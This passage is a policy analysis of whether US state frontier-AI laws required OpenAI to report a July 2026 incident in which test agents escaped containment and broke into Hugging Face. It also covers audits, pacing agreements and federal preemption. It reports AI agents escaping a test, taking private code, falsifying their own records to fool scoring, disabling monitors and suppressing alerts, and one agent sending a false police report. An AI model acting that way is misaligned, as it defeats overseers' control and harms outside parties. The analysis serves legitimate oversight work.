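SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of event. The table applies the definition of each kind to the July facts. The definitions come from an analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| Kind of event | What happened in July | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or takes a frontier model's weights, which results in death or bodily injury | Agents took four private code repositories, with no known injuries | No |
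| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | Agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, but with no known casualties and no known damage near $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, with no known injuries | No |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents falsified some of their own records during a hacking test | Arguable |

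The first three kinds depend on how the event turns out. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital's network. The loss of control is reportable if the agent switches off equipment and a patient is injured, but not if the developer stops it before it hurts anyone, even though the developer's failure to contain the agent is the same in both cases.

Legislators partly chose this result. According to the committee's list of changes, the bill was amended to answer its opponents, in part by limiting some kinds of incident "to those that actually result in harm". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the reporting thresholds when the law passed.

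California law requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches, as KQED points out, but it does not require a developer to reveal that its agents did the hacking.

### Does the exception for tests apply?

The fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, requires no injury. It therefore offers the best argument that OpenAI should have reported the break-in. The falsified records that METR found are some evidence of deception, but the agents were mainly trying to fool the test's scoring, and a court might not count scoring as a control.

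The law excludes deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this exception as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running, but on a closer reading of the text it does not apply. KQED's reading makes sense if "this behavior" means hacking, because OpenAI had switched off safety filters to see how well its models could hack. However, the behaviour described just before those words is deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, and OpenAI did not design its test to elicit that. KQED also reports that OpenAI told the models to hack but did not tell them to leave the test environment.

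Anthropic's escape test in spring 2026 is a clearer case for the exception, because the researcher had told Claude Mythos to break out. If developers had to report every successful escape in such tests, they would have a reason not to run them.

Even without the exception, the deception must show that a disaster on the scale SB 53 describes has become materially more likely. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", which supports the view that it showed such an increase in risk. The tampering METR found, however, consisted of small trials that were easy to spot. The Office of Emergency Services has interpreted the wording, but a court could read it differently.

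OpenAI's disclosure in early October may fit the definition better than the break-in does. Boone reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so by deception during ordinary work, the exception for tests would not apply. OpenAI may have reported this to the state, but the public cannot find out because the reports are confidential.

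The three Claude break-ins that Anthropic announced in July are further from meeting the definition. Anthropic had given the models internet access by mistake, so they did not need to deceive the company to get online.

### Would New York or Illinois have required a report?

Probably not. Both states' definitions resemble California's, so the July break-in would have met the same obstacles.

New York's law might also not cover the unreleased research model that most of the agents ran on, because it applies only to models with a link to the state. If OpenAI built and ran that model entirely elsewhere, the only model clearly covered would be GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model involved. New York's regulator might still use its rulemaking power to ask for information about such events.

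If the events had been reportable, the states would have differed most on when OpenAI had to report them. The deadline would have depended on which warning gave OpenAI enough information to start the reporting period.

| When the clock starts | California (15 days) | New York and Illinois (72 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June, when responders traced an alert to the test | 12 July | 30 June |
| 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents controlled a shared service | 20 July | 8 July |
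| 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in | 4 August | 23 July |

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. A 72-hour deadline starting on either of the two earlier dates would have passed before the break-in began. California's deadline would have passed during the break-in or a week later, depending on the starting date. An early report might not have prevented anything, because none of these laws lets the state order a developer to stop a test. But OpenAI would have had to describe the problem to an outside authority at about the time it was deciding whether to continue.

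### Could OpenAI have broken a different duty?

A large developer must follow its published framework even if it has nothing to report. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "high" capability, but requires them during development only if the model reaches the "critical" level. OpenAI could therefore argue that it did not violate the framework by poorly containing a test of an unreleased model below the "critical" level. The state could reply that running hundreds of agents on company systems was internal use, which the framework covers in some cases.

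OpenAI wrote the framework itself, and its wording had already caused a dispute. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group argued that the model's hacking ability meant the framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI said it had complied, and that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods.

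SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may fit the July events better. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI assured the public it kept its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Breaking an internal policy violates SB 53 only if the published framework contains the same promise.

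A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, but this duty does not require it to make an assessment. If OpenAI never assessed the research model, it had nothing to summarise, and failing to assess it would be a violation only if the company's framework promised an assessment. The framework must still describe how the company manages the danger of a model getting around oversight, and investigators could compare that description with what staff did in June and July.

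"It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing. The advocacy group ARI had objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Outsiders still knew little about compliance in early December, and the state's first summary of incidents was not due until 2027.

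### The attorney general's investigation

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was already expanding his office's work on AI before the break-in. In February, The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* described a new oversight programme and a continuing investigation of xAI. The investigation concerned sexual images people had made with the company's chatbot and did not involve the frontier law.

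By early September, Bonta had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. At the end of the month he subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state complains that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

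Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The company replied that it was working on misaligned behaviour and that the case targeted a problem at "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The case was still at an early stage in December.

The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices. A claim under it can rest on a violation of another law, so the case could still involve SB 53. The maximum penalty under the unfair competition law is $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53. But it also allows a judge to order a company to change how it operates, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. Boone reports that Bonta wants to force such changes.

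Four advocacy groups had filed a similar suit on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) mentions further incidents from the autumn, including one in which an agent got into an Australian government health database and another in which an AI model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the state, private groups suing under this law must show that the practice cost them money or property.

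States without frontier laws have also acted. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that the state joined a coalition of 15 states seeking answers about the break-in. So far, states have pursued the July events more through older investigative powers and general business law than through California's frontier-model law.

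### Would the vetoed SB 1047 have covered the break-in?

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it could have been triggered in several ways. The bill's wording supports his claim. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed a June 2024 draft that defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways. At least two fit the July events, because the models acted autonomously in ways no user had requested and OpenAI's technical controls failed.

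Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks or crimes, or something comparably grave. It was enough for such harm to become more likely, even if it never happened. The definition required no deception and made no exception for tests. A developer would have had 72 hours to report.

The claim is still uncertain. The state would have had to show that the break-in demonstrably raised the risk of a disaster, which is close to the question SB 53 leaves open. The bill also covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and that cost is not public for OpenAI's research model.

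Most of SB 1047 would have taken effect on 1 January 2025. The June draft required outside audits from 2028, but the version that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024 brought them forward to 2026. A first audit could therefore have been under way when the agents escaped. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI argues that the bill would have led to earlier audits and required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

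It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the break-in. Before training a large model, OpenAI would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. The bill also required safeguards before a model was used, but it exempted use purely for training or reasonable evaluation. OpenAI would have argued that its hacking test was such an evaluation.

Newsom's office replied that critics were ignoring SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the annual review in SB 53 covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, and that definition kept the July break-in outside the law.

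In 2024, eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical". After the break-in, most of them declined to comment or did not respond to Mission Local. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna argued that federal regulation would be better and called for an institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blamed for the incident. His argument is about which government should act and does not address Wiener's claim about what the bill covered.

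### Proposals to widen the law

On 21 August, a month after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major developer to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also wants stronger security throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

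OpenAI's wording would cover the Hugging Face break-in, where agents downloaded private code. It would probably not cover the German website incident, because the site was public and the agents filled it with messages but took nothing confidential. It would also not cover an agent that switched off OpenAI's own monitors, because no third party was involved. The amendment would also have to make these events reportable, because monitoring alone would not inform the state.

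In October, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks, according to Leathley (2026) in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*. That would go much further than reporting. Newsom had ordered state agencies in September to make recommendations on AI safety, but he leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide on most of the resulting bills.

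In their November report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and co-authors defend SB 53 as a "critical first step." They recommend that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, strengthen independent evaluation, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They treat how to sort incident reports as one of the main choices the state still has to make. Sorting matters because a broader definition of an incident would help little if the office receiving the reports could not tell which were urgent.

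At a hearing on SB 53 on 27 October, Bauer-Kahan promised a comprehensive package of bills as soon as the Legislature returned. State senators introduced the first proposals on 7 December. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) lists a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight, safety standards, and emergency shutdown plans, an idea revived from SB 1047. A California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, almost 18 months after the break-in.

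### The case against wider reporting

A broader definition could produce more reports than the state can use. Anthropic found break-ins in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. If one run in 100 had included a failed attempt to reach something off limits, and each attempt were reportable, the state would have received about 1,410 reports, or 235 for every run with a break-in. American banks, which can face penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions, filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could follow up individually.

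This is a good argument against reporting every failed escape separately, but not against reporting break-ins. A small office could handle reports of all 80 of OpenAI's alleged losses of control. Developers could report each intrusion into an outside system promptly and send a quarterly count of failed attempts.

Leaked reports could also help attackers. The July agents exploited flaws unknown to the software's makers, and a leaked report could reveal such a flaw before anyone had fixed it. SB 53 reduces this danger by requiring little detail, so a developer can describe an intrusion without explaining how to repeat it. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a report includes the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Some risk of a leak remains because the state can share reports with the Legislature,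 the governor and federal agencies.

The objection about testing is harder to answer. If every failure leads to a report, and perhaps a lawsuit, a developer that tests its models aggressively has a reason to make its tests easier. OpenAI admitted to losses of control, and California's complaint already uses that admission against the company. Other developers may now be more cautious about what they admit, or what they count as a loss of control.

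A reporting rule based on intrusions into other people's systems would avoid much of this problem. Developers could test freely for deception and would have to report promptly to the state only if a model broke into an outside system. They would still have a reason not to look for break-ins, because the reporting deadline would start only when they discovered one. A wider reporting rule would therefore also have to require developers to monitor models during testing, a requirement OpenAI has now asked for.

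## Can outside audits make a developer's word reliable?

Even if a state required developers to monitor their tests and report every break-in, each company would still decide how hard to look. A third-party audit, in which an independent body examines the developer's records, is one way to find out how hard a company looked. Illinois is the only state that will require such audits, starting in 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun giving outside evaluators access voluntarily.

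### What an auditor would examine

An auditor would begin by listing the promises in the published framework that someone could check. The list would include "We filter all conversations for questions about biological weapons" but not "We take biological risks seriously."

The auditor next checks the test records. If the framework promises a test for biological weapons risks before each release, the auditor asks for the raw results, the date and the exact version of the model tested. The records might show that staff tested an earlier version than the one they released, or stopped the test after a day.

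An auditor can check the safeguards by drawing a random sample of conversations and seeing whether the filter was running. If 5% of conversations bypassed it, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95^100). But the sample has to come from everything the company runs. Anthropic's contractor chats went without filters for 11 months, and an auditor who sampled only customers' chats would have missed the problem.

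Random sampling can easily miss rare events. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, so an auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. Auditors also need the incident log, which records alerts and what staff did about them. With OpenAI's log, an auditor could have traced the 27 June alert from the person who received it to the advice to carry on.

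Interviews can reveal what the log omits, such as why the on-call staff gave that advice and whether they felt able to stop the test. METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to judge those decisions in their review. An auditor would learn more by interviewing such staff without their managers in the room.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in this argument, since it tests models for dangerous behaviour and wants to do so inside the companies that develop them. But the facts support the argument, because most of the July agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

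### Following the rules and having good rules

An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules or whether those rules are good enough, and the answers may differ. Under xAI's 2025 framework, a model could pass the loss-of-control check even if it lied in just under half of the cases. If xAI ran the check and the model lied 49% of the time, an auditor checking compliance would have to report that xAI had kept its promise. An auditor assessing the rules would question whether a model that lies that often should be released.

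A developer's compliance with its rules is easier to judge than the rules themselves, which must be judged against a standard from outside the company. Two competent auditors should usually agree about compliance. But an audit of compliance alone favours developers that promise little. Such an audit might even have cleared OpenAI after the July break-in, because the company could argue that its framework did not require tighter containment for the research model.

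Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes something in between, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. For example, if a developer claims that its monitors catch agents that falsify their own records, an evaluator could have an agent falsify some and check whether the monitors catch it. The developer could pass an ordinary compliance audit by showing that the monitors were switched on.

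According to The Decoder, Amodei has also called for mandatory tests of the models by qualified third parties, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Such tests could reveal that a model is dangerous even if the company has followed all its own procedures.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois's SB 315 requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028. A company that first qualifies as large after that date, or shortly before it, has 90 days from qualifying to comply. The developer chooses the auditor, which must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in such experts, and it would not need a state licence to audit AI.

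Independence means that neither the auditor nor the developer has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but whether and how much it pays may not depend on the results.

The Illinois act limits the audit to one section, although Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as covering the act's obligations in general. The audited section contains the duties to publish and follow a framework, report on new models, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have. The auditor can still check how the developer handled incidents, because the framework must cover incident handling.

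The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions. The act does not mention interviews or hands-on access to models. An auditor who wanted either would have to argue that it falls under "materials" or negotiate for it in the contract.

In a signed report, the auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied and explain any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them real authority. That assessment may be the most useful part for overseeing agents. After July, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who could stop a test and who could approve restarting it.

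The report goes to the developer first. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may redact material only on the grounds that apply to its other published documents, which don't include avoiding embarrassment, but it makes the redactions itself.

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. But the act exempts any unredacted copies in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. An attorney general could try to subpoena one.

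A developer that skips the audit faces the same fines as for other violations of the act. An unfavorable report is not itself a violation, but the attorney general can use it as evidence of any violations it describes. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a developer that hired its first auditor in December 2028 might not publish anything until well into 2029.

### Why California and New York have no equivalent

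Lawmakers in both states considered audits and dropped them. According to LAist, California's legislators cut them from SB 53 even though a draft report by Newsom's expert panel had recommended that an independent outside party evaluate advanced models. Industry opposition is the most likely explanation, because the bill lost other safety provisions after lobbying.

Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act also required audits, but New York later replaced much of the act's text with language from California's SB 53, which had already dropped its audit requirement. Like SB 53, the amended act requires large developers only to describe their use of outside testers.

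California has since begun to prepare for audits without requiring them. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills. Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations", with rules on their expertise, methods and independence. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments. Congress has draft proposals for federally licensed auditors.

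Even the rules for auditors can involve a conflict of interest. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 2025 version of *SB 813* notes that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying organisations the bill would create.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

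Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They randomly split 473 plants into two groups. For 233 plants, they assigned auditors by lottery and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Separate teams repeated some of the measurements at a random selection of these plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other 240 plants stayed under the old system.

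Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

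The plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show the separate effects of the lottery, the central payment and the repeat measurements.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, is a much larger but less rigorous study with similar results. It covers nearly 17,000 factory audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory, rather than its customer, paid for the audit, and when they had audited the same factory before. The audits were not randomly assigned, so the factories that paid for their own may have differed in other ways.

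| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, trial | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A lottery | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The developer, but not according to results |
| Who repeats the auditor's checks | No regular repeat checks | A separate team, at random | No one is required to |
| Extra pay for accuracy | No | In the second year | No |

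Illinois's system is closer to the Gujarat system that failed, because under SB 315 a developer that dislikes one auditor's report can choose another auditor the following year. Illinois bans linking auditors' pay to results, but that would not have solved Gujarat's problem, because an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient even on a fixed fee.

The lottery would be harder to copy because Gujarat had hundreds of plants, whereas only a handful of AI developers and a few qualified auditors could take part. It is also easier to recheck smoke than a judgment about whether internal controls are adequate, though a second team could still redraw the sample of conversations or trace the same alerts. Central payment looks the easiest to adopt. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering the law, so legislators could have the state hire the auditors and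 add their fees to that charge.

Publication may give AI audits an advantage. Illinois will publish a version of each report through the developer's website, so an auditor who overlooks something obvious risks public embarrassment. But that risk did not protect Enron's investors. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for the company, approved accounts that hid large debts before both companies collapsed.

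In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter says that developers should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them or tie any reward to the findings. SB 315 clearly covers rewards tied to findings, but it doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would disqualify an auditor.

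The issue has already come up in voluntary evaluations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of the company's evaluators and says evaluators should not hold Anthropic's shares or depend on it financially. Accenture is much too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two companies have a partnership, announced in December 2025, to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. That partnership would probably rule Accenture out under the forum's condition on other business.

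### Can auditors do the work?

Few people outside the developers understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and the developers can pay more than a nonprofit. METR has six employees working inside Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It is also one of OpenAI's assessors and helped investigate the July break-in. If METR made a mistake or became too friendly with the developers, its reviews of several companies could have the same flaw.

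Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections of about 30 models above the legal threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. However, Illinois requires an audit of each large developer, not of each model. If a dozen companies each needed a team of ten, the country would need 120 auditors. Much of the work, such as comparing dates and tracing alerts, requires ordinary auditing skills more than knowledge of AI. The 2028 start gives firms time to train people, and Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before then.

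The lack of agreed standards is harder to fix. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accounting, where auditors have detailed rules for checking a company's books. Frontier AI safety has no comparable rulebook. AB 1405 has a similar problem because it requires registered auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" appropriate to the system, according to the bill text in ETO AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that audits work best with a defined set of expectations.

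A compliance audit can use the developer's own framework as its standard if the promises in it are specific. An auditor can check a promise to page staff within minutes of an alert, but would find it much harder to fail a company that promised to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their wording vague. Auditors could discourage this by listing the promises they found too vague to check. SB 813 also provides for working groups to identify safety standards, which could eventually let auditors judge whether the rules are good enough.

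Giving auditors access also creates a security risk. An auditor may see how a developer's defences work, which flaws its agents have found, and its trade secrets. A spy could get a job with the auditor more easily than with the developer. SB 315 therefore lets developers require auditors to work on company premises, keep what they see confidential, and limit their note-taking and copying. Most checks can be done without giving the auditor a copy of the model's weights.

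These protections could also hinder an auditor. An auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to compare what two managers said a week apart. The act also names no one to settle disputes over whether a restriction is excessive. One solution would be to let the auditor keep full notes in a secure room at the developer's office, where state officials could also read them.

Even generous access is not enough, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) puts it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes. If another team cannot repeat a test, the public has to trust the evaluator as well as the developer.

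### The call for verified pacing

On 3 September 2026, five state lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws called on all frontier developers to go beyond those laws and immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). The companies would agree to pace their development until progress on safety had overtaken the race for more capable models, and third parties could verify their compliance.

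The lawmakers said the agreement would not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond. Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* linked the call to the new reports on the Hugging Face break-in and also mentioned the release of GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity.

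Verification matters because rivals, like the two developers in the earlier example, can cooperate only if each can see what the other is doing. An auditor both trusted could confirm that each had slowed down without revealing either company's secrets to the other.

The pace of progress itself would be harder to verify. An auditor could count chips and check when a training run started, but a better training method can speed up progress without changing either. Anthropic has conceded that its threshold for research speed is difficult to apply.

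The heads of four leading developers endorsed slower development nine days after the lawmakers' call, though they were not openly replying to it. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for frontier development to be paced, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis all supported it within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). An Anthropic researcher had already resigned, warning of the danger to humanity (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

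David Sacks objected that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He wrote that failing to do so would show that they wanted regulation that favoured them or were trying to influence the election. Amodei accepts part of the objection, writing that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese developers allows.

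The clearest result so far is access for evaluators. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside teams offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents had broken into. However, it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

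On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but finds that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

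Each of these arrangements is between one developer and its chosen evaluators, whereas the lawmakers had asked for one framework that all the developers negotiated together. The arrangements also remain voluntary. In a letter to Senate leaders that September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups had asked for audits that were "both mandatory and conducted independently". California may also try to put pacing into law. On 4 December, Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* announced a bill meant to make AI safety keep up with innovation.

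## Can the federal government set the state laws aside?

Congress could cancel Illinois's audits before the first one begins in 2028, along with most of what California and New York require of frontier developers. By early December 2026, two attempts had failed and a third was unfinished. The Trump administration had meanwhile tried to weaken state AI laws without a new statute.

### How federal law overrides state law

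The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject. A court can also set aside a state law if nobody could obey both it and a federal statute, or if it obstructs Congress's purpose. For example, if a federal statute required developers to keep an incident secret for 30 days and a state law required them to publish it within 15, the federal statute would override the state law.

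A federal agency can override state law only with powers that Congress has given it, as the Supreme Court held in 1986 in a dispute between Louisiana's utility regulator and the Federal Communications Commission. A president acting alone has even less power. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court ruled that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts set aside their own procedural rules. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue a state, but it can't cancel a state statute.

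There is no comprehensive federal AI law that state laws could conflict with, so anyone who challenges a state AI law in court has to rely mainly on the Constitution.

### Challenges under the Constitution

The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have long read it as limiting the states even when Congress has not acted. In the main recent precedent, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to strike down California's pork ban merely because it changed how businesses elsewhere operate. Challengers can still argue that a state law discriminates against out-of-state firms or burdens trade excessively.

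A Commerce Clause challenge to SB 53 looks weak because the law treats a developer in Seattle the same as one in San Francisco and mostly requires paperwork. The challenge would be stronger against a state law that dictated how developers train their models, because a company that trains one model for the whole country cannot comply in only one state.

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make companies speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and extremism. The court thought the law forced the companies to take positions on contested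 questions.

A judgment about whether a model could help someone kill 50 people is closer to an opinion than to a fact like the model's release date, so a developer could compare it to the reports in *X Corp.* The state would answer that SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and requires only that the developer describe them. Incident reports also go to a state office in confidence, which makes them look more like ordinary business regulation. Letting developers write their own rules weakens the frontier laws but probably makes them easier to defend in court.

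### Two failures in Congress

Republicans first tried to stop state AI laws through Trump's 2025 budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the push for a provision that would have banned state and local AI regulation for ten years. State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to pass the ban, while Amodei of Anthropic publicly opposed it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

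That November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise looked for a way to add similar language to the annual defence bill. Trump backed the idea, calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it a poison pill, and congressional leaders left it out of the final bill in December.

Neither attempt changed the law. Opposition to preemption is probably weaker than the 99–1 vote suggests, though, because the moratorium offered no federal safety rules in exchange. Some senators who rejected it might accept a bill that included such rules.

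### What the administration tried without Congress

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of a federal broadband programme's funding not needed for building networks.

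The order did not override any state law or create new grounds for a lawsuit. Its funding condition puts pressure on states, but may be open to challenge because Congress controls federal spending. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration authorities, since Congress had not authorised him to.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework would shield developers from lawsuits, override state laws on their liability and create no new federal rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). It was a request to Congress and had no legal force.

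The administration came closest to removing a state AI law in Colorado. xAI's suit, which the Justice Department joined, led to a temporary block on the state's 2024 act. Legislators replaced the act before any judge had decided whether it was constitutional, so the suit set no precedent. The suit probably added to the pressure on legislators, but they had already been trying to narrow the act.

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

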